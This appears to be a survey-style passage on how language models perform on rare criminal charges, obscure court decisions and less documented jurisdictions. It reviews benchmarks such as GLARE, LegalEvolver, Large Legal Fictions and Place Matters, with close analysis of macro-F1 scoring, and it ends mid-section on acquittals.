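RareCases has too few criminal cases to show whether models name rare charges less reliably than common ones. In *GLARE*, Yang, Deng and Dou (2026) took their cases from the much larger CAIL2018 and reported separate scores for charges they call difficult. Every system they compared did far worse on these charges than on the full test by one measure, although their best system did slightly better on them by another.

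### Equal shares for every charge

Yang and colleagues used the same number of test cases for each charge, so accuracy equals the average recall across charges and common charges don't dominate it. In a test like this with 200 charges, a model that could no longer recognise the ten rarest could lose five points of accuracy, compared with about a tenth of a point on CAIL2018 as a whole.

A balanced test makes a model's predictions of rare charges look more trustworthy than they would be in court. Suppose a model recognises 90% of snatching cases and mistakes 1% of robberies for snatching. With equal numbers of both, about 99% of its "snatching" answers are right. If robberies outnumber snatchings by twenty to one, only about 82% are. *From Graph to Word Bag* (2024), a study of easily confused charges, addresses this by also reporting macro-F1 on an imbalanced test set.

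### Scores on the difficult charges

The difficult subset contains charges with fewer than 100 cases, such as bribing a unit (giving a bribe to an organisation), and charges that are easy to mix up, such as robbery and snatching. In Chinese law, robbery involves violence or threats, while snatching means grabbing property and running.

The table shows scores for charges. Qwen2.5-32B is an open Chinese model from 2024, and QwQ-32B is a related model from 2025 that reasons at length before it answers. In the third row, QwQ-32B also received similar past cases with their outcomes. GLARE, the team's system, adds further help.

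| System | Macro-F1, full test | Macro-F1, difficult charges | Accuracy, difficult charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 69.1 | 39.3 | 60.2 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.9 | 57.0 | 78.4 |
| QwQ-32B with past cases | 87.1 | 65.5 | 84.6 |
| GLARE with QwQ-32B | 88.6 | 75.7 | 90.7 |

Macro-F1 is lower on the difficult charges than on the full test, by 30 points for the weakest system and 13 for the strongest. But GLARE's accuracy was a point higher on the difficult charges than on the full test, where it was 89.7%.

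### How macro-F1 can fall without extra errors

The contradiction may come from how macro-F1 counts wrong answers. Suppose a subset has ten robberies and ten snatchings, and a model classifies nine of each correctly but labels the remaining robbery as theft and the remaining snatching as extortion.

| Charge | Cases in the subset | Right answers | Wrong answers naming this charge | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
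| Robbery | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Snatching | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Theft | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extortion | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Accuracy is 90%. Macro-F1 is 0.95 if the average covers only robbery and snatching, but 0.47 if it covers all four charges, because the subset contains no theft or extortion cases and those charges can only score 0. In the full test, the same mistakes would lower the scores only slightly. For example, if the test also had ten thefts and the model recognised them all, the one robbery mislabelled as theft would lower the F1 for theft only from 1 to 0.95.

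Researchers can easily compute the four-charge average by accident. By default, the *f1_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, averages over every label that appears in either the correct answers or the model's answers. Researchers who cut a test down to a subset and rerun the function must list the labels they want, or the average will include charges outside the subset. Yang and colleagues don't state which labels they averaged over, so this is only a possible explanation of their results.

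A little arithmetic makes it more plausible. In a balanced test with one charge and one answer per case, each wrong answer is a miss for the true charge and a false positive for the charge that the model named. If every charge has n cases, a miss lowers its charge's F1 by at most 1/n, and a false positive by at most 1/(2n). Averaged over all the charges in the subset, the total loss is therefore at most one and a half times the error rate:

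macro-F1 ≥ 100 − 1.5 × (percentage of wrong answers)

GLARE got 9.3% of the difficult cases wrong, so its macro-F1 over the subset's own charges should be at least 86, but the published figure is 75.7. The other three systems in the table also score below the minimums implied by their error rates, although Qwen2.5-32B is only a point below.

If each case had one charge and one answer, either the average included charges from outside the subset or the subset wasn't balanced. If outside charges are the whole explanation, about one for every four charges in the subset would be enough to produce GLARE's figure. An unbalanced subset would be more worrying, because if the rare charges had only a few cases each and the confusable ones had many, accuracy would mostly reflect the confusable charges, and the low macro-F1 could come from real failures on the rare ones.

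The name "macro-F1" is also ambiguous because researchers calculate it in two ways. Some compute F1 for each charge and average the results, while others average precision and recall first and then combine the two averages. Suppose a model recognises all ten robberies but also labels nine of ten snatchings as robbery. The first formula gives 0.44 and the second 0.64. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) showed that the two scores can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank models differently. The second formula favours models with lopsided errors, such as those that often choose a common charge over a similar but rare one. Readers usually can't tell which formula a paper used. Of 42 papers describing research competitions that *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) examined, only 10 gave a formula for their metric.

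### Cases with several defendants

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on CMDL, a dataset of Chinese criminal cases with several defendants. There the two measures agree.

| System | Accuracy, full test | Accuracy, difficult charges | Macro-F1, full test | Macro-F1, difficult charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.4 | 57.4 | 77.2 | 64.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 77.9 | 67.9 | 82.1 | 72.9 |
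| QwQ-32B with past cases | 83.6 | 72.8 | 86.3 | 74.8 |
| GLARE with QwQ-32B | 86.5 | 76.0 | 88.8 | 79.5 |

Every score falls by 9 to 13 points, so the difficult charges really are harder, at least in these cases. These drops are better evidence of that than the larger macro-F1 drops on CAIL2018.

Outside help narrows the gap between difficult charges and the others on CAIL2018, but not on CMDL. On CAIL2018, the gap in macro-F1 falls by nearly half, from 24 points for QwQ-32B alone to 13 for GLARE. On CMDL, accuracy improves on all kinds of charge, but the gap is 10.5 points with GLARE and 10.0 without it.

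### Rare, confusable or both

A single score for the whole subset can't show whether models fail because a charge is rare or because it resembles another. A model that has hardly seen a charge needs information about it, while a model that mixes up two charges it knows well needs to compare them more carefully. Yang and colleagues blame a lack of legal knowledge in the 2025 version of their abstract, but in the 2026 version they stress that models pick a plausible charge without weighing close alternatives.

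A charge can be both rare and easily confused with another. Bribing a unit, for example, is rare and easy to confuse with bribing an official. Snatching is easily confused with robbery, and *From Graph to Word Bag* treats it as a low-frequency charge. The paper's method, which trains a model to attend to legally important words, got 106 more snatching cases right. That gain could come from better handling of rare charges, of confusable ones, or of both.

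*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) sets out the dominant theory Chinese courts use to define crimes. Every crime has four elements: who committed it, what interest the law protects, what the person did, and their state of mind. Two charges are easy to confuse when they share most of these elements. If a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it, the choice between theft and fraud depends on whether the owner meant to give up the phone or only to lend it for a moment. The researchers also edited case facts so that they no longer supported the charge, but most classifiers still predicted it. Such a classifier has learned which words usually accompany a charge and could easily miss the one fact that separates that charge from a similar one.

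Models can confuse even the most familiar crimes. Liu and colleagues describe two men who forced a traveller at a station to buy insurance and took cash, a bank card, a phone and a necklace. The court called it robbery, but BERT without the team's additions predicted fraud, presumably because so much of the case description concerned insurance and money.

To separate the two causes, a test needs charges of all four kinds:

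| | Easy to tell apart | Easily confused |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Dangerous driving | Fraud and extortion |
| Rare | Destroying a border marker | Bribing a unit |

Existing tests cover parts of this table. *JUREX-4E* (2025) uses three pairs of easily confused charges, including fraud and extortion, with more than 1,900 cases of each charge, so none of them lacks examples. *SECaps* (2018) uses the frequency bands of Criminal-S, so some of its rare charges may also be easily confused.

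Liu and colleagues tested rare charges separately from frequent but easily confused ones. Their results suggest that rarity is a much bigger problem than confusability for classifiers that learn only from labelled cases. GLARE reports a single score for rare and confusable charges together, so its results can't show whether the same is true of language models.

### What GLARE gives the model

GLARE adds three kinds of help while the model is reasoning about a case:

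1. A longer list of candidates. The model names the charges it thinks might apply, and the system adds similar ones from a structure prepared in advance.
2. Past cases with reasons. The system finds similar cases, each with an explanation of why its charge was right and the alternatives wrong.
3. Targeted search. When several charges still seem possible, the model searches the web for the difference between them, for example between negligent homicide and causing a serious workplace accident.

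One of the explanations concerns a defendant named Song, who bought two forged tax invoices to document a company's rent payments. The correct charge was issuing false invoices. According to the explanation, possession of forged invoices was the wrong charge because possession was only the means to the fraud, and because the law applies the more serious charge when one act fits two. Possession carries at most two years in prison, and issuing false invoices carries up to seven. A language model wrote these explanations after being told the correct charge, so some of them may give reasons the court never considered.

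The explanations are meant to solve a problem with ordinary retrieval. A model given only the facts and outcome of past cases can copy the charge from whichever case looks most similar, which is risky when two charges share most of their facts. An explanation can identify the fact that decided the charge, and the model can look for that fact in the new case.

The team removed one part at a time and retested the system on the full CAIL2018 test:

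| System | Charge, accuracy | Law article, accuracy | Law article, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GLARE | 89.7 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| Without the longer list | 89.6 | 90.3 | 85.2 |
| Without targeted search | 89.6 | 90.4 | 86.5 |
| Without past cases and reasons | 80.0 | 81.6 | 75.4 |

Nearly all of the benefit for charges comes from the past cases and their explanations. Removing either of the other two parts lowers the score by only a tenth of a point. Yang and colleagues argue that the longer list helps the model recognise rare and ambiguous charges. This is reasonable, because a model can't choose a charge it never considers. But they ran this experiment on the full test, so it can't show how much the list helps with the difficult charges. The list seems to matter more for finding the right article.

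On the difficult charges in CAIL2018, supplying past cases raised QwQ-32B's accuracy from 78.4% to 84.6%, and adding the rest of GLARE raised it to 90.7%. The weaker Qwen2.5-32B went from 60.2% to 82.6% and then to 86.9%. Retrieval worked quite well even though Yang and colleagues report that relevant past cases are hard to find for these charges. The weaker model's large gain suggests that many of its errors came from missing information. But a model can also improve by copying the outcome of the nearest past case, so these gains are weaker evidence of legal reasoning than gains from supplying only the statute would be. The search must also exclude the test case, since past cases and test cases come from the same court website.

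### Why BERT beat larger models

BERT did better in the GLARE experiments than Qwen2.5-72B, a far larger language model, when Qwen had no outside help. Yang and colleagues give two reasons. BERT picks from a fixed list of charges, while a language model has to write out the name of the charge. BERT was also trained on labelled criminal cases, so it learned distinctions that Qwen had not been trained to make.

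Newer results make it possible to check both. *LegalEvolver*, a November 2026 study by a team that includes all three GLARE researchers, uses balanced sets of 1,000 cases from CAIL2018 and 2,000 from CMDL, together covering 201 charges. If most of these charges appear in the CAIL2018 set, each has only about five cases, enough for a fair average but not for a score on any single charge. These are the results for naming charges without outside help:

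| Model | CAIL2018, accuracy | CAIL2018, macro-F1 | CMDL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.9 | 34.6 | 73.6 |
| GLM-4-32B | 60.1 | 40.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6 | 42.3 | 69.4 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 67.1 | 42.9 | 72.5 |
| Qwen-Max | 76.4 | 67.9 | 83.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 76.4 | 68.7 | 79.3 |

The fixed list probably does affect the scores. Qwen3-14B got 34.4% of the CAIL2018 cases wrong, so by the formula above its macro-F1 should be at least 48 if all of its answers were charges in the test, but it was 42.3. Hunyuan-A13B is nearly eight points below its own minimum. Both models may have given charges that the test didn't include, or written a charge's name in a form that counted as a separate label. BERT can't make either mistake because it chooses from the fixed list, and its score is well above its minimum. Some of its lead in macro-F1 may therefore come from being given the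 official names, which are a small part of legal knowledge.

Training on labelled cases explains much of the rest of BERT's advantage over the general models. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on successful attempts at criminal cases raised its accuracy on charges from 56.9% to 76.6%, almost exactly BERT's level. Qwen-Max matched BERT on CAIL2018 and beat it on CMDL without such training.

None of the language models in this table is among today's strongest. Nearly all the models that Hu and colleagues tested did very well on charges, but that doesn't guarantee high scores on other tests. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.0% on their test, ChJGBench, but 81.4% on CMDL in the GLARE experiments. Having to distinguish between several defendants may explain much of that difference, and the scoring may differ too. How the best current models would do on GLARE's difficult charges is unknown.

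### Teaching a small model to search

Searching legal sources can help a model identify rare charges, but only if it searches for the right thing. In *LegalEvolver*, Qwen3-8B could search four collections: 491 articles of criminal law, past cases, 7,214 passages of official interpretation, and sentencing guidelines. Access to these collections alone raised its accuracy on CAIL2018 charges by only 1.3 points, to 58.2%.

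The researchers traced many of the failures to poor search queries, which were often too general or left out decisive facts. In the case of the borrowed phone, a search for the elements of fraud returns a general definition. A better query describes how the man got the phone and asks whether the owner gave up the property, because theft and fraud differ on that point. The model also tended to keep searching for evidence about its first guess. This should be especially harmful with rare charges, because a model that starts with the common charge may never read the article on the rare one.

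LegalEvolver trains the model to search better in three stages:

1. The model attempts each training case several times, and the researchers rewrite some of its queries to produce more varied attempts. They then fine-tune the model on the attempts that led to the correct article, charge and prison term.
2. A larger language model compares successful and failed attempts at the same case and turns the differences between their queries into scoring rules. One rule might reward a query for including the amount of money involved.
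3. The small model practises on more cases and earns rewards for good queries as well as for correct final answers. As it improves, the larger model revises the rules to fit its remaining mistakes.

Here is how Qwen3-8B did on charges with each kind of help. All of the systems used the same four collections.

| Help given to Qwen3-8B | CAIL2018, accuracy | CAIL2018, macro-F1 | CMDL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
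| None | 56.9 | 34.6 | 73.6 |
| Basic search | 58.2 | 35.3 | 75.9 |
| GLARE, without training | 76.1 | 68.2 | 82.1 |
| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 76.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then rewards for correct answers | 78.2 | 69.4 | 82.1 |
| LegalEvolver | 79.4 | 71.9 | 84.4 |

Most of LegalEvolver's gain comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Rewarding good queries, rather than correct answers alone, adds 1.2 points of accuracy on CAIL2018. That is 12 cases out of 1,000, which could be due to chance. The gain on CMDL is 2.3 points, or 46 cases out of 2,000, which is less likely to be due to chance.

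GLARE's result is more striking because, without any training, it improved the small model about as much as fine-tuning did on CAIL2018 and more on CMDL. A court or law firm with no labelled cases of a rare charge couldn't fine-tune a model on it, but could still give the model the statute, related charges and any past cases that exist. Part of GLARE's 34-point gain in macro-F1 may come from showing the model the correct names of the candidate charges, but this would explain most of the 19-point gain in accuracy only if many of the original errors were naming errors.

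Search also has limits that better queries may not remove. In *LRAS* (2026), another study of legal search, a model looked up information for some of the questions it had previously got wrong and corrected 28.7% of those answers. The rest stayed wrong because the search missed the relevant law or the model misapplied it.

*LegalEvolver* reports no separate score for rare charges, so a two-point gain could have come entirely from common ones. Grouping the existing answers by how often each charge occurs in CAIL2018 would show where the gain came from and would require no new test cases.

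## Little-known decisions and less documented jurisdictions

A court decision or local law can count as rare if little text mentions it, even when the legal problem is ordinary. Models make more mistakes about obscure US decisions than about famous ones, and more about the law of some cities than of others. It is harder to show that scarce text causes the difference between cities.

### Questions about 15,000 US decisions

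In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) tested language models' recall of US federal cases. They drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most federal cases begin. They spread the sample over time and across regions, so it includes many decisions that few lawyers would look up.

The researchers wrote 14 kinds of question. Existing databases supplied the answers to nine of them, such as who wrote the majority opinion or whether the court affirmed the decision below. The other five, which include a case's facts and its central holding, had no ready-made answers. For these, the researchers asked each model the same question twice, with a setting that lets its answers vary, and used GPT-4 to check for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the method misses mistakes that a model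 repeats, so it gives only a minimum hallucination rate.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023 and long out of date. On the questions with known answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. The test is meant to measure memory, so training-data contamination isn't a concern.

These are GPT-4's hallucination rates in percent. For the first four questions, the model was given a few worked examples beforehand. The last two rows are minimum rates, based on 100 cases from each level.

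| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49 | 83 |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80 | 96 | 92 |
| What is its citation? | 69 | 47 | 27 |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45 | 50 | not asked |
| What are the facts? | 46 | 75 | 71 |
| What is the central holding? | 60 | 83 | 77 |

Across all nine kinds of question combined, the rate is lowest for the Supreme Court, higher for the appeals courts and highest for the district courts. The first row exaggerates this rise because its question includes the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. There is one Supreme Court, but there are 13 federal appeals courts and 94 district courts, so a random guess among the courts at that level would be wrong 0%, 92% and 99% of the time, respectively.

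Asking whether a court affirmed or reversed allows a fairer comparison, because the question has two possible answers at both levels. GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time on the Supreme Court and 50% on the appeals courts, the error rate expected from random guessing. On facts and holdings, it did much worse below the Supreme Court, but slightly better on district courts than on appeals courts. The differences between district and appeals courts are small enough to be chance, so the evidence is stronger for a gap between the Supreme Court and the lower courts than for a steady decline in accuracy from each level to the next.

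The citation row shows the opposite pattern, possibly because of refusals. Dahl and colleagues counted a refusal as no hallucination, so a model that declines to answer questions about obscure cases looks more reliable on them. They report that refusals were generally rare. But when GPT-4 had to quote from a decision without seeing examples first, its hallucination rate was 31% for the Supreme Court and 0.1% for the lower courts, and it is very unlikely to have known the obscure opinions better.

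### Famous cases, regions and periods

Comparing cases within the Supreme Court avoids many of these problems. The researchers ranked its decisions by prominence, using a measure based on how central each one is in the network of citations between cases. Hallucinations became less common as prominence rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above about the 90th percentile. Because the court and the questions were the same, this is the best evidence in the study that being little known makes a case harder for a model.

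The age of a decision also matters. The models did best on Supreme Court decisions from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. Badhe and colleagues describe two causes of scarce knowledge that fit this pattern. People write little today about the distant past, and recent events may come too late for a model's training. But prominent cases may cluster in certain periods, so some of the effect of prominence could be an effect of age.

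Among the appeals courts, the models did best on those covering California, New York, Pennsylvania and New England, and tended to do worst on those in the middle of the country. The exception was the court for Washington, D.C., where they did worst of all, even though lawyers generally consider it the most influential appeals court. The models may have been trained on less text about its decisions than its influence would suggest, or questions about its cases may be harder.

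When the models were wrong about who wrote an opinion, they named a few justices far too often. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, who wrote the famous *Amistad* opinion, and PaLM 2 favoured John McLean. Badhe and colleagues explain that training encourages this because a model that doesn't know a rare fact makes smaller errors on average by predicting a common answer.

When asked what year the Supreme Court overruled a decision it had never overruled, GPT-4 accepted the false premise 53% of the time and PaLM 2 did so every time. Someone reading about an obscure case is more likely to make such a mistake and less likely to notice that the answer is false.

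Most of these questions ask for facts that a lawyer would look up, and a model connected to a legal database can look up many of them. The overall rates also cover two centuries of cases, which isn't the mix that lawyers ask about. Searching helps but doesn't eliminate errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later tests, commercial research tools that search legal sources before answering still got between 17% and 33% of questions wrong.

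### Training frequency as a cause

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provided the original evidence that models learn a fact less reliably the fewer training documents mention it. For each question in several trivia-style datasets, a program identified the entities in the question and its answer, such as people and places, and counted the training documents that mentioned the same entities. For a question about who wrote a court opinion, it would count documents naming both the case and the judge.

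Accuracy rose with the number of relevant documents in the training text. This held across several collections of text and models of up to 176 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Obscure facts might be harder for some other reason, so the researchers also retrained a model without the documents relevant to some of the questions, and it did worse on those questions.

By one estimate, the models of 2022 would have needed to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on rarely mentioned facts when answering from memory alone. Retrieval made the models less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in training.

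This evidence applies quite directly to the question of who wrote an opinion, which has one answer linking two names. The effect is harder to predict for legal rules.

A rule can appear in text that doesn't cite its source. For example, a leaflet for tenants may state that landlords in California must return deposits within 21 days without mentioning the Civil Code. A count of documents that mention the statute would miss this leaflet, so it may greatly underestimate how well documented the rule is.

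A model can also work out an unfamiliar rule from familiar ones. If twenty legal systems let a buyer cancel a contract because of fraud, a twenty-first probably does too. Scarce text should therefore cause the most errors where local law departs from the usual pattern. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) point out in *Position* that these errors are easy to miss, because a rule taken from the wrong legal system may be correct in that system.

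Singapore's law, for example, belongs to the English common-law tradition, but *SG-LegalCite* (2026) explains that only Singapore's own precedents bind its courts, while foreign decisions can merely persuade them. A model could describe an English decision accurately and still be wrong to present it as Singapore law.

Finally, remembering a rule and applying it are different skills. *CoLoTa* (2025), a dataset about everyday reasoning with obscure subjects, notes that earlier studies of rare knowledge had focused on memory for facts. Kandpal's experiments make it plausible that a model will fail to recall an obscure statute, but they don't show that it would apply the statute badly if given the text.

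### The same problem in three cities

To compare a model's knowledge of different places, researchers need questions that make sense in all of them. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) borrowed an approach from comparative law, which is to start from a practical problem and see how each legal system solves it.

One study tested three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 100 problems from an online legal advice forum, 25 each about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. The researchers rewrote each problem as a short scenario without clues to its location, then asked the models about it in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. One scenario is about how long a landlord can keep a deposit after the lease ends.

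The model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Because answers varied, the team asked each question ten times and kept the most frequent response. Two lawyers on the team then looked up the cited provisions and labelled the 900 responses:

- Accurate, if the summary matched the provision in all essential respects.
- A minor hallucination, if it matched in most respects. In the deposit case, one model correctly gave the Californian limit of 21 days but cited the wrong subsection.
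- A major hallucination, if it was worse than that. For a defendant in Sydney who planned to flee before trial, one model cited a provision on an unrelated subject.
- No law, if the model didn't identify a written law that applied.

Both lawyers labelled about a quarter of the responses, and they agreed reasonably well (a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

| City | All hallucinations | Major hallucinations |
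|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the rates measure errors in citations and summaries, so they overstate how often the practical advice was wrong. For example, the tenant in Los Angeles was given the right number of days.

The "no law" label also affects the comparison between models, but barely changes the one between cities. Across all responses, the hallucination rate was 53% for Gemini, 52% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude. These rates count responses that cited no law as free of hallucinations, and a quarter of Gemini's responses cited none. Among responses that did cite a law, Gemini's rate was 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

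Curran and colleagues suggest that how often a place's law appears in the training data may partly explain the differences between cities. California has 39 million people and New South Wales, the state around Sydney, has 8 million, and more people should mean more law firm websites and blog posts about the local law. They couldn't test this because the companies don't publish their training data. Population can't be the whole explanation, because about 60 million people live under the law that applies in London, yet the models did worse there than in Los Angeles.

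Another possible explanation is how each place organises its law. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London. Californian family law sits mostly in one Family Code, while English family law is spread over several Acts, so a model has more chances to pick the wrong one. The forum may also matter. The researchers had to remove American terms such as "DMV" (a vehicle licensing office), so many of the original problems were probably American and may fit Californian law better.

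A comparison within Sydney better supports the frequency explanation. Employment law there is largely federal and applies across Australia, while tenancy law is set by the state. When the models cited the federal Fair Work Act, they hallucinated 39% of the time. They cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act 32 times and never got it completely right.

Housing might simply be a harder subject. A comparison with the other two cities could test this, because the same housing and employment problems appear in all three.

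| City | Employment | Housing | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 42.7% | 54.7% | 12.0 |
| London | 48.0% | 61.3% | 13.3 |
| Sydney | 41.3% | 78.7% | 37.3 |

The models did worse on housing than on employment everywhere, but the gap was almost three times as wide in Sydney. On employment, they did as well in Sydney as in Los Angeles. This is consistent with the models knowing national law better than state law. However, each percentage covers only 75 responses to 25 problems, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The state's tenancy law may also be unusually awkward to cite.

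Across the ten repetitions, the more often a model gave exactly the same response, the less likely that response was to be a hallucination. Someone asking about a poorly documented law could repeat the question and treat changing answers as a warning.

### Colombian law

Manrique and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,042 questions about Colombian law, without web access. Law students and the project's legal team wrote the questions in ten areas of law, and specialists reviewed them. Of the questions, 305 are multiple-choice, 682 need a short written answer and 55 are longer problems. The models include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which are more recent than those in the city comparison but not the strongest available at the end of 2026.

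Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest multiple-choice score, 90.5%. On written answers, no model scored above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, so multiple-choice questions are an easy way to compare models but a poor measure of how good their written answers are.

A score of 0.451 measures how closely the answers matched an expert's reference answers, not the percentage that were right. Two language models, one of which was also among the 15 being tested, made the comparison. Three-quarters of the score is an F1 for the factual claims that match, and the rest measures similarity of meaning. A correct answer can therefore lose points for including claims that aren't in the reference. If the reference makes two claims and a model states both plus four other true ones, its factual F1 is only 0.5. With a similarity of 0.9, the whole answer scores 0.6.

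The team also used a stricter scoring system, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, and compared its ratings with those of human experts on a sample. GPT-5.4 rated 8.8% of the answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the experts rated 41.8% as useful. Both ranked the models in much the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

Citations show more clearly what the models don't know. Of 5,140 citations to legal provisions, 53.2% were correct, 45.2% pointed to a real provision that didn't support the claim, and 1.6% pointed to one that doesn't exist. The share of correct citations ranged from 90.3% for GPT-5.4 to 23.1% for Nvidia's Nemotron 49B. In the human check, the judge never flagged a citation problem where the experts saw none, but it missed some that they found, so the true share of correct citations may be somewhat lower.

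Many of the worst results came from questions about a single obscure fact. Of all the tasks, the models scored lowest on naming the judge responsible for a ruling, with an average of 0.24, and highest on explaining the distinction between two legal concepts, with an average of 0.51. Seven of the ten hardest written questions required a specific judge's name or article number.

Some of those rulings date from 2024 or 2025, after some of the models had finished training. But one dates from 2003, and four of the questions concern a 2022 law on conciliation that was public before any of the models came out. Recency can't explain the failures on these older materials, but a scarcity of text about them probably does. The models also did badly on some tasks that the researchers classified as legal reasoning, such as describing the factual background of a case, which also requires remembering the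 case.

Taking the majority answer from several models didn't help. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, six points below the best single model. Repeating a question to one model can reveal uncertainty, but agreement between models may only mean that they share a misconception.

### Singapore law, with and without the facts

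SG-LegalClarify tests current models on a legal system that operates in English, so its results can't be due to a foreign language. Scale AI, an American company that evaluates AI models, built the test with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) describes the test and its results.

Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions about Singapore law. They left necessary facts out of 760 of them and paired each of those with a complete version, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. One is about the penalty for speeding on an expressway. The answer depends on the vehicle, its speed and the driver's existing penalty points, and the model being tested can ask a simulated user for these facts. A panel of three language models grades the answers against criteria written by experts.

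| Result for 19 models | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of required criteria met | 53.8% | 63.0% |
| Best model | 69.8% | 77.8% |

The models were particularly weak at finding the law, meeting only 56.5% of the criteria for identifying the right rule even with web search. Singapore's statutes are easy to find online, so a model that can search relies less on having learned them in training. The remaining errors may come from poor searches, from missing differences between Singapore's law and that of other common-law countries, or from questions that would be hard in any jurisdiction.

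The paired versions isolate a problem unrelated to scarce text. Without web search, the models asked no questions in about 39% of the scenarios with missing facts. Even when models with web search asked about every missing fact, they reached the correct conclusion only 55.6% of the time. Unfamiliar law therefore does not account for all of the lost points.

Sehwag argues that a model with general common-law knowledge may go wrong where Singapore law differs. Lawyers could make the questions a direct test of this by marking which ones have the same answer in England. A model that relies on English law should do well on those and badly on the rest.

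### Finding local help

Some local information has little to do with legal doctrine. A person facing eviction may need the name of an office that takes eviction cases in their county, and perhaps only a few web pages mention that office.

In 2026, Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures tested 23 AI systems on civil legal problems and published results for 252 scenarios in six US states. The systems could search the web and ask questions. According to EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations*, the systems met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining legal concepts but only 30% to 50% of those for directing people to a specific local service.

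Of the 23 systems, 21 included national directories in at least 70% of their final answers. A directory isn't a false answer, but the user still has to work out which of the listed services covers their area. The older models likewise gave a widely known answer in place of a specific one when they named famous judges.

The two kinds of criteria come from the same test, with the same evaluator, but referrals might score lower than explanations even if local services were well documented. This is because a referral has to match a particular office, while a good explanation can take many forms. Comparing referrals in large cities with those in rural counties would better test the effect of scarce information.

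### What a lower score in one country can mean

Singapore's 69.8% and the best model's 88.6% on LegalBench don't show whether models know Singapore law less well than the law LegalBench covers, because the tests use different kinds of question and different marking. The same problem affects comparisons with the written answers on Colombian law, where the language also differs.

The table shows what each comparison keeps the same.

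| Comparison | Same questions | Same language | Same marking | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and obscure Supreme Court cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | Age and subject of the cases |
| Supreme Court and lower courts | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Number of possible answers |
| Los Angeles, London and Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes | Content and organisation of the law |
| Colombia and the United States | No | No | No | Nearly everything |
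| Singapore and the United States | No | Yes | No | Most things |

Among the comparisons between countries, only the three-city one can support a claim that models know one place's law better than another's. Even there, the same question can be harder for one city than for another. If one city's rule on deposits has a single deadline and another's has five exceptions, a model could do worse on the second even if its training data covered both equally. Having local lawyers answer the questions would show how much the difficulty differs between cities.

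Researchers need to test the effect of language separately, for example by asking the same models the Colombian questions in both Spanish and English. If the scores stayed the same, the language of the questions would probably not be the problem. A model might still have learned less about Colombian law because most writing about it is in Spanish, but comparing Colombia with another Spanish-speaking country would also control for that.

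Testers can check whether a model fails because it doesn't know the law by giving it the relevant provisions. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark for Thai law, separately tests what models remember, how they use a search tool and how well they apply provisions they are given. When a group of small open models made for Thai answered from memory, they cited the sections the court had used in only 2% to 15% of the questions. Further training on Thai text had added little knowledge of the law. Some models never used the search tool, so it did not improve their answers.

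Even when given the right sections, the open models had trouble applying the statute to the case, so Thai law is hard for them for more than one reason. Running the same three tests on the law of a well-documented country would show which of these difficulties are worse for Thai law.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose another useful check, in which the place in a question changes but the legal source in view stays the same. A Californian statute on deposits can support advice to a tenant in Los Angeles but not to one in Sydney. A marker that only checks whether the statute exists and concerns deposits would accept both answers. They have tried their scoring method only on 18 answers they wrote by hand, so it isn't known how often real models fail this way.

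## Acquittals, dropped prosecutions and revised statutes

A dataset of convictions can test whether a model identifies the crime a defendant committed, but not whether it recognises that there was no crime. On tests that include innocent defendants, several models found most of them guilty. Similarly, when researchers change a statute, models often give the answer that was correct under the old version.

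### How cases drop out before trial

In China, prosecutors review the cases police send them, and only those they indict go to trial. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, report that the acquittal rate in public prosecutions has stayed below 0.1% since 2010. CAIL2018, the source of many tests on criminal cases, leaves out even those few acquittals.

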